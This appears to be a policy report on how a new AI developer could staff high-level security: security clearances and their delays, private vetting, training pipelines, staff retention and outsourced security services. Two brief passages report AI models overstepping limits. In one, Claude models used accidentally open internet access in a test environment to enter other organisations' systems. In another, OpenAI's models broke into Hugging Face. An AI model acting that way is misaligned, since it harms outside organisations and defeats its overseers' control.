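Under US rules, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government body that awards contracts, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it by sending a request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that vets most contractors. According to Jones's 2026 guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*, on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, one of the main reasons for rejection is that the sponsor hasn't shown a genuine need for classified access.

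An entrant therefore can't do classified work without a facility clearance, but it can't get the clearance unless somebody needs the company for classified work. Until it has one, it normally can't sponsor its own employees for clearances either. An incumbent that does classified work for the Pentagon already has a facility clearance, while a company that hasn't trained its first model has little to offer an agency.

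However, Jones explains that a company can usually bid for a classified contract without a clearance, as long as the bid requires no secret information. If a cleared contractor wants to use an uncleared company as a subcontractor, it must ask the government to start the clearance process. The Department of Homeland Security has also sponsored clearances for some employees of critical infrastructure companies, so that they could receive threat warnings without a classified contract. An entrant might therefore get a sponsor before it reaches the frontier, for example by selling a small model that sorts intelligence reports, but this would depend on an agency or a larger contractor wanting that product.

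### What the government checks about the company

DCSA examines who owns and controls the company. A senior manager, a facility security officer and an official in charge of countering insider threats all need personal clearances, though one person may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA can also require clearances for other people with influence over the company, such as an investor who can veto board decisions.

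A company under foreign ownership or control is ineligible for a facility security clearance until it has taken measures that satisfy the government. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, suggests limiting foreign shareholders or setting up a subsidiary that does only government work. Limiting foreign shareholders could make it harder for an entrant to raise the hundreds of millions of dollars it needs for training, because it rules out some of the richest investors.

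DCSA says it can't give an average time for a facility clearance. ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* puts the average at 120 to 180 days or more, but that figure is unofficial, and ISI sells compliance services to companies seeking clearance. A company has 20 days to send in its documents and 45 days to request investigations of its key managers.

Many companies lose time through their own mistakes. DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages of documents a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Jones. Companies often send a chart of their staff when the agency wants a chart of their owners, or describe their foreign contracts too vaguely. A security officer who has done this before would avoid these errors, though a good lawyer probably could too. The queue has shrunk to 247 pending cases in fiscal year 2025, from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. But DCSA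 still defers most facility clearances when government funding lapses, according to its *NISP Notification*.

The company needs a separate approval, beyond the clearance, to keep secret documents on its premises. NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, recorded an industry representative's complaint at a March 2026 meeting that accrediting facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. An entrant that only wants to learn about threats can avoid this delay by sending someone to read the reports at a government office.

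### From application to decision

The employee completes a long form about her past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and the company's security officer submits it. Investigators then check records and interview people who know her, and adjudicators decide whether she is eligible. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published DCSA's averages for contractors in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June).

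| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both clearance levels. A DCSA adviser explained at the March meeting that investigators had worked through their backlog so quickly that cases built up at the adjudication stage. About 3,000 cases for the highest level of clearance and 9,000 for the level below were waiting. The head of the Pentagon's appeals office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so an entrant has more reason to worry about delay than refusal.

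Some applicants can start earlier on temporary eligibility, which usually lasts up to a year. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that only US citizens with no adverse information on file qualify, and that the government can withdraw the eligibility without appeal. If the government withdraws it from a manager on whom the company's temporary facility clearance depends, the company must remove her from that post or lose the facility clearance. There is no published figure for how long applicants wait for temporary eligibility.

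A Top Secret clearance may also not be enough to get the information an AI developer wants. Agencies keep much of their intelligence about foreign services in restricted compartments. Each agency decides whom to admit to its own, and some require a polygraph test. Jones found no published times for these decisions, but ClearanceJobs reports that many candidates wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, because of polygraph backlogs and complex cases. For an entrant that hopes for warnings from the NSA or the CIA, 243 days is an optimistic estimate.

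The company and its staff mostly have to be cleared one after the other, so the delays add up. The totals below use ISI's range for the facility clearance and start on the day DCSA accepts the sponsor's request.

| Employee | Wait after the facility clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New applicant for Top Secret | 243 days | 12 to 14 months |
| New applicant for Secret | 197 days | 10 to 12 months |
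| Holder of a current Pentagon clearance | 1 or 2 days | 4 to 6 months |

An entrant can recruit while it waits for its facility clearance, which takes about six months. At two hires a month, it would find 12 specialists in that time, and the last could have a Top Secret clearance about 14 months after the start. The company can also apply for someone who hasn't joined yet, provided she starts work within 45 days of approval, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide. She can keep her old job in the meantime, and the entrant doesn't have to pay her while she waits.

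### Why the published averages disagree

ClearanceJobs reported that Top Secret clearances took an average of 227 days in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The average two quarters later was 243 days, but that figure covers all cases, while the earlier one covered only the fastest 90 percent. The 16-day difference therefore does not by itself show that clearances are taking longer.

The change in counting could explain the whole difference. If the fastest nine-tenths still took 227 days on average, an overall average of 243 means that the slowest tenth averaged

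10 × 243 − 9 × 227 = 387 days

The slowest tenth of cases quite plausibly averaged more than 387 days, since difficult cases can take more than a year. If they did, the other cases had become faster.

Government-wide averages understate how long contractors wait. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator writing for ClearanceJobs, points out that these averages combine contractors and civil servants with a very large number of military recruits. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the fastest 90 percent of Secret clearances took an average of 156 days for contractors and 92 days government-wide. For Top Secret, the averages were closer, at 227 and 205 days. An entrant that planned around the government-wide figure for Secret would expect its cleared staff about two months too early.

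The investigation backlog was roughly 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another guide from ClearedJobs.Net. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, later reported a low of 98,000 in January 2026, but the backlog then grew to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council attributes the rise to extra requests from the military and other agencies, and to alerts about people who already hold clearances. If those cases also reach the adjudicators in a rush, waits could lengthen in 2027.

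All of these numbers come from a system that has often reported processing times inaccurately. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, checked 42 statistics on processing times and found 36 of them inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. GAO chose seven agencies for the check and doesn't claim that other agencies have the same error rate, but those seven report on over 90 percent of the people with clearances.

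Most of the errors had a single cause. DCSA was supposed to discard the tenth of cases with the longest total times and average each stage over the rest, but it also discarded the slowest cases within each stage. A case that was quick overall but spent a long time in adjudication was left out of the adjudication average, which made adjudication look faster than it was. At one agency, the reported 28 days for initiation should have been 36. The mistake affected figures that Congress and the public saw from 2020 to 2024, and made the Pentagon appear to have met a target for contractors that it had missed.

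DCSA says it corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the 243-day average should not contain this error. GAO also found that the official measure counted time only from when the applicant submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days spent completing and correcting it. A new measure due in fiscal year 2026 was meant to include that time, but Jones could not establish whether the 2026 figures already do.

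*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that average times for new Top Secret clearances grew steadily from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Pentagon originally promised a new computer system for vetting by 2019 and now expects to finish it in 2027.

### Recruits who already have a clearance

An entrant with a facility clearance can avoid most of the wait by hiring people who hold a current clearance. Within the Pentagon's system, the average time to accept such a person was one day for sixteen consecutive quarters, then rose to two. This average excludes moves between the Pentagon and other agencies. An unresolved alert on a recruit's file can stop her from joining a new project, and contractors complain that nobody tells them when the government will resolve it.

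Federal rules forbid contractors to build up a "cache" of cleared employees, so incumbents can't simply stockpile clearances to keep cleared staff from entrants. Contractors may request only as many clearances as their work needs, but a large contractor can justify more than an entrant because it has more classified work.

The government can restore a former official's access without a full new investigation if she hasn't been away too long. The limit is changing. DCSA's 2021 handbook for contractors requires a key manager who has been without a clearance for more than 24 months to start again with a new form. Under the current reform, people repeat initial vetting only after more than five years away. But the government did not expect its database to support this shorter process until September 2026.

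Someone who left 18 months ago should therefore have little trouble getting cleared again. After three years, it depends on which rule the sponsor's agency applies, and after six, she is in the same position as a first-time applicant. Under the older rule, the clearances of the wave of officials who left government in 2025 become harder to revive during 2027, which matters to an entrant that wants to hire them.

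Former senior officials may also lose their clearances. At the March meeting, an industry representative said that contractors had received no formal guidance on executive orders, dating back to January 2025, that removed clearances from former intelligence leaders who sit on company boards. An entrant that appoints such a person for her contacts may find that she can't receive classified information.

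### Which posts need a clearance

A developer needs cleared staff to receive classified warnings about attackers or to do classified work for the government, but not to protect its own weights.

An entrant cannot use the clearance process to have the government vet the custodians of its model weights for free unless those people also have classified work to do. The handbook for contractors states that needing background investigations is not the same as needing access to classified information, and DCSA discontinues requests from companies that need only the investigations.

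A company that only wants to receive classified warnings might need just two or three cleared people, such as the head of security and the counterintelligence lead. They couldn't repeat the warnings to uncleared colleagues, but they could often act on them. If an agency told the head of security that a foreign intelligence service had got into a supplier, she could stop buying from that supplier without giving the reason. This works less well when engineers need the technical details to find an intruder. The agency would then have to release an unclassified version, or the company would need cleared engineers too.

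Classified products require many more cleared staff. A developer that adapts its model for a secret military network needs cleared researchers and support staff, perhaps dozens, but an entrant can postpone that business. For most entrants, the wait for clearances therefore delays defence sales and access to intelligence, while the rest of the security team can start work as soon as the company trusts them.

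### Vetting without the government

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes how a company might establish that trust by itself. The company would assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the most dangerous models and to critical infrastructure.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and audits of computer accounts |
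| 3 | Also reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and her referees, and notice of travel |
| 5, for custodians of the weights | Also intensive monitoring, special rules for handling the weights, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Applicants at every level complete a "Private SF-86", named after the government's form. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The government used to reinvestigate people only about every five years, though it now also checks records continuously. The draft allows people to start work before the checks are finished if the company adds other safeguards, so private vetting need not delay an entrant much.

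Companies can vet applicants faster than the government partly because they have less to check. They can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has shown interest in an applicant. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a company's form usually risks only losing the job. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests.

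Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is sufficient against the attackers they have in mind. They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information sharing, and new legal powers. To get a classified contract, an entrant would again need to find a sponsor. If a customer or regulator accepted only government clearances for SL5, every custodian would have to wait in the clearance queue, rather than just two or three people.

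It is hard to say how much worse private vetting is, because nobody has published a test of how many spies either method catches. Government vetting does miss some. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to the Soviet Union. A company can tolerate somewhat weaker vetting if it follows the draft's other rules, such as the two-person rule and the cap on outgoing data, but these rules do less to stop an employee from describing a secret technique from memory.

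### Foreign nationals

Normally, only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. In rare cases, the government grants a foreigner limited access to specific information, up to the Secret level. Many of the best AI researchers are not American, so an entrant whose founders come from abroad may have few people it can put forward for clearance.

A company may vet anyone under the private scheme, but it will know less about an applicant who has spent most of her life in another country. Records there may be closed, and calls to former colleagues could alert the intelligence service the company is guarding against. Thiergart and colleagues base the levels on access and leave the criteria for judging individual applicants to a separate document. A company that excludes people because of their nationality may also break anti-discrimination law unless a government rule requires it to.

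Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, citing The Information, reports that US officials had discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order issued in June 2026, but a letter to Anthropic on 12 June revived the fear of a crackdown. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the Anthropic models concerned, but it could impose similar controls on other models. A ban on foreign staff would hurt incumbents too, but they could move those staff to other projects and fill the gaps, whereas a start-up that lost three of its eight researchers might not survive.

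### Britain, France and recent US measures

An entrant that moved to another country would still need a sponsor. In Britain, individuals can't apply for national security vetting themselves, and a company needs a government contract or the backing of a cleared contractor to get a facility clearance. Foreign nationals can get some British clearances, but applicants normally need about five years' residence for the middle level, Security Check, and ten for the highest, Developed Vetting. France also clears people only at their employer's request, for jobs that require access to secrets. But a French developer such as Mistral AI has an advantage there, because a government that wants a national champion has a reason to give it classified work early.

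In the United States, Congress has done more to widen access to secure sites than to speed up clearances. Section 874 of the 2025 defence authorization act created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared classified computer systems instead of building their own secure sites. An entrant that qualified could avoid the 12 to 18 months that accreditation takes, but its staff would still need clearances. A December 2023 defence act repealed the law that set a 60-day target for clearance decisions, and the replacement law doesn't specify a number of days.

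ClearanceJobs describes an Intelligence Authorization Act provision that would have the government write an "AI Security Playbook", in consultation with AI developers, covering model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. The playbook might help an entrant avoid some mistakes, but it wouldn't provide a sponsor or shorten the wait for clearances.

The most promising measure is the June 2026 presidential memorandum on partnerships with willing AI companies. Its list of possible help includes "assisting with personnel vetting," according to Just Security. An agency could, for instance, check a company's key applicants against government records without granting them clearances, which would address the main weakness of private vetting. An entrant would benefit most from getting this help before its first frontier training run, when it has no advanced model yet but is choosing the people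 who will have access to one.

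## Whether training can enlarge the pool in time

An entrant that can't hire a dozen specialists might train some of them or hope that others will. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so a person who starts training in late 2026 has two to three years. A custodian can learn her job in that time. For an intrusion hunter, an architect or a counterintelligence lead, it depends on what she already knows and who teaches her.

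### CyberCorps scholarships

The US government's CyberCorps programme pays for up to three years of study in cybersecurity. Scholars must then work for the same number of years in a government cybersecurity job or a related post, such as one at a national laboratory. According to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), 5,341 people had graduated by October 2025. The programme admitted about 400 scholars a year between 2018 and 2024.

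CyberCorps graduates might become specialists through the government jobs they take after their degrees, though not through the degrees alone. The NSA has hired 846 of them, 18 percent of all those placed, while the FBI has hired 113 and the CIA 73. If that share holds, about 70 people from each year's intake would go to the NSA. Not all of them would work on intrusions by foreign states, and some would stay at the agency for their whole careers. The programme therefore probably gives companies a few dozen possible recruits a year at most.

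Training also takes a long time. A student who begins a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2028 and finish her government service in 2030. Anyone who completes both by 2028 must have started by about 2024. NSF recorded 477 new scholars in 2024 but only 64 in 2025, when it paused enrolment for the autumn. That drop won't reduce the number of people leaving government service until about 2029. NSF lifted the pause in January 2026, and in July it made the first awards under the programme's new name, CyberAICorps, to 14 universities, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*.

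The programme may not return to its old size. CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026), from an association of American graduate schools, shows the programme's funding falling from $72.1 million in fiscal year 2025 to $60 million in 2026. The White House requested $21.7 million for 2027. If the cost per scholar stayed the same, the request would pay for 30 percent as many scholars as in 2025.

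Graduates have also had trouble finding the government jobs they are required to take. NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3 percent, but this excludes 410 graduates who were still looking and had not reached their 18-month deadline. Counting them lowers the rate to about 88 percent. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that agencies including NASA began withdrawing job offers in February 2025. In April 2026, CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reported that CISA had cancelled its summer internships for scholarship students, after telling applicants in February that it would have 100 places. The government's personnel office told CyberScoop it was confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. MeriTalk's *OPM NSF Defer Job Obligations for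 CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reports that the office had earlier planned to extend many graduates' deadlines at once.

An entrant could hire some of these graduates. A scholar who misses the deadline has to repay the scholarship, and one student told Defense One that they would owe about $150,000. Some scholars were considering company jobs with salaries high enough to pay off the debt. An entrant could offer to repay the debts of ten scholars, for up to $1.5 million, and get well-trained beginners who could work as custodians or reviewers. But they would then miss the years at an agency like the NSA that might have made them specialists.

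It is unclear how many graduates eventually leave government for companies. NSF surveyed 440 people one to eight years after they had finished their service, and 48 percent had spent less than three years in their first post. NSF counts a move to a different post at the same agency as leaving, so many of them may still work for the government. Some alumni have moved to companies. Dan Guido, a former NSA intern, founded the security firm Trail of Bits, and Elizabeth Schweinsberg spent nine years detecting threats at Facebook and Google before returning to government. Both are in the programme's hall of fame, so their careers are not typical.

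The Pentagon has tried a faster method. Its new apprenticeship lasts 12 months, requires no degree and pays $22,584 a year, according to IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance*. *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026) reports that, even at that salary, more than 15,000 people applied before the Pentagon closed applications early. Its scholarship scheme, the Cyber Service Academy, had just 24 scholars in its 2026 summer programme, according to the department's technology office (DoW CIO, 2026). Beginners evidently want to enter the field, but there are far fewer places where they can learn from people who have dealt with foreign intelligence services.

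### What Unit 8200 suggests about training time

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, is the best-known example of a military unit whose veterans start security companies. Gil Shwed, who served in it, co-founded Check Point in 1993, and another veteran, Nir Zuk, founded Palo Alto Networks in 2005. Nadav Zafrir, a former commander of the unit, co-founded Team8, which starts and funds security companies, and became Check Point's chief executive in 2024.

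Most recruits join at about 18 and many leave in their early twenties. If they are competent by then, someone with the right talent can learn parts of this work in three to five years, much less than the ten years' experience ASML wanted in a counterintelligence officer. The unit doesn't publish its size, but press estimates run to about 5,000 people. If members served five years on average, about 1,000 would leave each year, more than twice CyberCorps's usual intake.

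However, the unit has two advantages that a company can't copy. The army can test a whole generation of school leavers and take the most able, so some of its veterans' success comes from selection rather than training. Recruits also learn by spying on real foreign targets, which a company may not lawfully do. This work teaches them how an intelligence service gets into a network, but gives them less practice in keeping such a service out and none in deciding whether a colleague has become a spy.

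An American entrant would gain only a little from these veterans. Many would rather start a company than join one, in which case the entrant could become their customer. Those who aren't US citizens normally can't get a security clearance. The entrant would also have to consider whether a recruit still has ties to a foreign intelligence service, even a friendly one.

### A fellowship run by the SL5 Task Force's head

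Programmes aimed specifically at AI security are much smaller. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, mentors a group of fellows at MATS. MATS describes the group's focus as "founding and field-building", so it seems intended more for people who will start organisations than for future intrusion hunters. MATS doesn't say how many places the group has or where its former members now work.

Thiergart's own career shows what such a programme can do. As a MATS fellow in 2023, she worked on a technique for steering a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. Within three years she was leading the effort to write the first SL5 standard. But her fellowship wasn't in security, and she became an organiser of specialists.

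Her team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. A fellow who worked on one could learn which designs fail before anyone builds a real site, which is close to what a security architect needs to know. If the group took five fellows twice a year and half of them went on to security work, it would add ten people by the end of 2028. That would hardly change the size of the pool, but an entrant needs only about two architects, so a company that hired two of those ten could benefit a good deal.

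### Engineers moved to security work

The fastest route is to use engineers a company already employs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company put security ahead of its other work in April 2026. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to help. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

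These engineers could do a lot right away. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so that a thief who reaches the weights can't simply send them to an outside server. It made internal services check each other's identity before exchanging data, and it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This work doesn't require experience with foreign spies, and it can greatly reduce the risk of theft. With Nevo's illustrative figures, the chance that nobody leaks the weights rises from about 36 percent to about 82 percent when the number of people who can read them is cut from 50 to ten.

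OpenAI's effort was similar in scale. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint involving more than 250 people from security, product and research teams. They covered more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, with AI agents writing the fixes. It isn't clear whether the sprint overlapped with the reassignment of a quarter of production engineers in August. After Reuters asked about its security, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, according to The Indian Express.

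The engineers closed many serious issues in a day, which supports the view that incentives had been the main obstacle to this kind of work. But they were fixing known types of flaw, and somebody still has to notice the problems that aren't on the list. Anthropic says its own effort missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In one such test environment, a mistake had left internet access open, and Claude models used it to get into other organisations' systems. More engineers working through the same list would not have found that mistake.

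A reassigned engineer also can't easily recognise a state intruder if she has never encountered one. Anthropic's engineers extended the software that records activity on its machines, which gives an intrusion hunter more evidence to examine. But an engineer who has spent her career on product features doesn't know which small oddity in those records is worth a week of investigation.

She is even less prepared for counterintelligence. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and had looked for which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The accusation is unproven. An ordinary engineer could restrict those documents and record who searches for them. A counterintelligence officer would have to connect the searches with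 the man's contacts outside the company, then decide, usually without proof, whether to question him, watch him or suspend his access.

This route favours companies with many engineers. If Anthropic's 150 worked for three months, they put in 450 engineer-months, although some of that went to reliability and privacy. An entrant with 20 engineers would need almost two years to do as much, and would build nothing else in that time. But it has much less to fix. If its systems needed a fifth of the work, all 20 could finish in four and a half months.

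| Route | People | Time before they can help an entrant | Where they usually go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps | About 400 new scholars a year until 2024, 64 in 2025 | Usually four to six years, including government service | Government first, and some later to companies |
| Unit 8200 | Perhaps 1,000 leavers a year | Three to five years of service | Security companies, including their own |
| Thiergart's MATS group | Probably a handful a year | Months, for those with a technical background | Probably new organisations and research |
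| Engineers already employed | About 150 at Anthropic and more than 250 in OpenAI's sprint | Weeks for hardening, but probably years for hunting intruders | Back to product work at the same company |

### How quickly specialists can train others

An experienced engineer who wants to become an intrusion hunter already understands networks and software, and mainly needs real cases and somebody who can explain them. A reasonable guess is that she would need two to three years beside a specialist, and that someone who wants to lead counterintelligence would need considerably longer. The number of people who can learn this way depends on how many specialists are willing to teach.

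Suppose there are S specialists, a share f of them teach, and each brings k people to a useful standard by the end of 2028. The number of new specialists is then

S × f × k

If one specialist in ten teaches two people, the pool grows by 20 percent. A pool of 550 would gain 110 people, and one of 5,500 would gain 1,100. If the pool is small, a few large employers could hire all the new specialists just by keeping up their 2026 pace. This growth also depends on trainees having enough real attacks to learn from, which is less likely at an entrant than at Google.

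Training is more useful to an entrant as a way to hire fewer specialists. The small SL5 team in the example had a lead and a deputy in each of six professions. If the entrant recruited only the six leads, and each trained an engineer as her deputy, hiring at two specialists a month would take three months instead of six. Deputies who began training in late 2026 would be ready for some of the work in 2028 or 2029.

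In the meantime, though, each lead has no experienced substitute. If the counterintelligence lead resigns after a year, nobody can take over her cases or finish training her deputy. The entrant would also fall short of the ten experienced people that RAND asks for at SL4 until the deputies had dealt with real state attackers, and it can't choose when those will attack. Practice attacks by outside testers would help if the testers were good enough to imitate a state.

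A company that waits until 2028 to start will find it harder to train specialists in time. The Institute for Security and Technology allows three to six months for activating SL5. Reassigned engineers can finish a lot of hardening in that time, but nobody can become an intrusion hunter or a counterintelligence lead that quickly. The company would have to start training them before it knew whether it would need SL5.

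### Who keeps the people an entrant trains

Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the one that provides it. A worker with general training can earn her full value elsewhere, so her employer has to match that salary or lose her. In a competitive market, the employer therefore can't recover the cost of training her. Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learned.

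Intrusion hunting is mostly general in this sense. Consider an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and spends half her time for two years learning it, which costs the entrant $300,000. Afterwards she is worth $500,000 a year to any AI developer. If the entrant can keep her for $400,000 a year, it recovers the cost of training her in three years. If a rival offers her $500,000 on the day she finishes, the entrant must either match the offer and recover nothing, or train somebody else. The entrant could ask her to take a lower salary during training, and she might well agree, since the training would raise her pay by $200,000 a year.

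In practice, companies do pay for general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered one explanation in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and tested it with data on German apprentices. An employer knows how good its own workers are, but other companies don't. They hesitate to offer high pay to someone whose employer might want her to leave, so the employer can pay a skilled worker less than she is worth and keep the difference. Secrecy should make this effect stronger in security, because an intrusion hunter often can't tell a rival company what she has caught. But specialists form a small community and know one another's reputations, so a rival's security chief may need only one phone call to find out how good she is.

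Acemoglu and Pischke also showed that an industry can settle into one of two patterns. Where few people change jobs, employers keep the people they train, so they train many. Where people change jobs often, rivals have less reason to doubt the ability of someone who leaves, so they offer higher pay and companies train fewer people. AI developers recruit aggressively from one another, which suggests the second pattern. If so, every developer might want a larger pool of specialists but leave others to pay for it.

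An entrant can allow for some losses by training more people than it needs. If it wants six deputies in place two years after their training ends, and 5 percent leave each year, it has to train seven, because 6/0.95² is about 6.6. If 20 percent leave each year, it has to train ten. But it has only six leads to teach them, so heavy losses would use more of the leads' time as well as more money.

CyberCorps deals with the problem by making people who leave early repay their scholarships. A company in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has less freedom to do the same. Since January 2026 the state has banned most contracts that make employees repay training costs when they leave, and its courts generally don't enforce non-compete clauses. Companies usually offer stock instead. If an employee's shares become hers over four years, she gives up half of them by leaving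 after two. That may keep her at a start-up whose value is rising quickly, but a rich competitor can compensate her for the shares she loses.

The risk of losing trained staff differs by role. A custodian mostly learns one company's rules, rooms and machines. That knowledge is worth little to another employer, so she has less reason to leave, and the entrant could replace her within months if she did. Much of an architect's knowledge concerns a particular site, but the rest is useful elsewhere. An intrusion hunter can take nearly everything she has learned to a competitor, and her replacement would need another two or three years of training.

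## Whether outside services and AI tools can replace in-house specialists

An entrant that trains an intrusion hunter may lose her to a richer company as soon as she is useful. It could instead pay an outside firm for the time of experienced specialists, or give its ordinary engineers AI tools that do part of the work. Both options appeal to a company that can't find enough specialists to hire. But some of the work is deciding who may access the model weights, and a company that leaves those decisions to an outsider must guard against that outsider too.

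### Work that outsiders can do

Outside firms do best at work that varies little between clients. An analyst who learns at one company how a state hacking group disguises its traffic can look for the same disguise at the next. If her firm has a hundred clients, she may see more state intrusions in a year than a specialist at a start-up sees in ten years. Managed security services, which monitor, test or defend clients' systems under contract, sell this experience to companies that could not acquire it themselves.

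| Work | What an outside firm can do | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch records of network activity day and night | Decide what to shut down when something looks wrong |
| Incident response | Send investigators to work out what an intruder reached | Know its own systems well enough to answer their questions |
| Attack testing | Imitate an attacker | Watch the test and fix what the testers find |
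| Threat intelligence | Report who attacks AI companies, and how | Act on the warnings |
| Secure hosting | Provide guarded buildings and hardware | Control which people and programs can read the weights |
| Custody of the weights | Very little | Approve every copy and every exception |
| Decisions on staff access | Check an applicant's records | Decide whom to trust and whom to suspend |
| Counterintelligence | Train staff and advise on difficult cases | Notice changes in a colleague and follow them up for months |

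Custody, access decisions and counterintelligence mostly have to stay inside the company. A custodian employed by another firm is one more person a foreign service can recruit, and the developer has less power to monitor or discipline her. Counterintelligence also depends on knowing the staff. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, the former CIA officer at Control Risks, teaches executives to recognise spies who stage chance encounters at a gym or coffee shop, according to The Straits Times. An entrant can buy that training, but an executive who has such an encounter must report it to someone who knows what he is working on and who else has had a similar one.

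The developer also needs people who can judge the supplier's work. If a monitoring firm reports no intrusions, a company without its own intrusion hunter can't tell whether there were none or the firm missed them.

An entrant might employ only six of the 12 specialists in the earlier estimate, which assumed a lead and a deputy in each of six professions. It would want both counterintelligence officers, both network engineers, one intrusion hunter and one hardware engineer. Consultants could design the secure rooms and the protection against leaking signals, since most of that work ends when the building is finished. Hiring six people instead of 12 would halve the time the entrant spends on recruitment. This division is a guess, and a customer that insisted on RAND's minimum of ten experienced people for SL4 might refuse to count contractors.

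### Ten specialists for five companies

Suppose five entrants would each need ten specialists to deal with a serious intrusion. If each company hires its own, they need fifty in total. An outside firm with ten could serve all five, as long as no two clients have serious intrusions at the same time.

If each client has such an intrusion one week in fifty, and the intrusions are independent, a client that calls for help will find the team already busy with one of its four other clients about 8 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). If intrusions occur one week in ten, the figure is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴).

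Intrusions by states are unlikely to be independent of one another. The SolarWinds attack reached 18,000 organisations through a single update, and five AI developers probably buy much of the same software. An intelligence service that wants frontier models may also target all five in the same month. An outside firm with ten specialists shared among the five could then send each client only two, so it would replace two hires per company rather than ten.

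A large supplier has less trouble with this, because its other clients are banks and hospitals that the same campaign may not target. But it may serve an incumbent that pays far more than an entrant does. The entrant would need a contract that guarantees a set number of people within a set number of hours, and the supplier would charge for keeping them available.

Monitoring is easier to share because it is steady work. Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five employees, so five entrants doing this separately would need about 25. If an outside firm can watch all five networks with two people on duty, it needs about ten. That saving doesn't depend on clients having emergencies at different times, although two people would struggle if alarms came from all five networks at once.

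### What an entrant can buy

Even the richest developers call in outside investigators. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. It also had METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, assess the models' behaviour. But OpenAI's own security team had already discovered the unusual activity, and the outsiders confirmed and extended its work. The case therefore offers less support for relying on outside services without an in-house security team.

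Any company with enough money can hire a commercial response firm, but these firms usually negotiate their fees in private. A specialist at the top of the usual pay range costs $500,000 a year. If a firm charged $1,000 an hour, hiring it would be cheaper for a company that needed fewer than 500 hours of help a year. Most entrants probably need less than that, unless they have a breach that takes months to investigate.

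Irregular, a supplier that specialises in AI, tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and advises developers on security. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study that defined SL1 to SL5. An entrant can therefore get advice from someone who helped to define the levels it is trying to reach, though a firm that sells such advice also gains when customers demand high levels. Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed theft of technology, has a similar interest. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Strider's chief executive as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

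Cloud companies can take over more of the daily work. An entrant that rents chips from one doesn't have to guard a building or inspect every cable. In her testimony to Congress, Joyce described a method Google offers to businesses, in which AI agents behave like attackers inside a customer's network. The agents look for a route from the internet to a sensitive system, so the customer can fix the flaws along it before thousands of less important ones.

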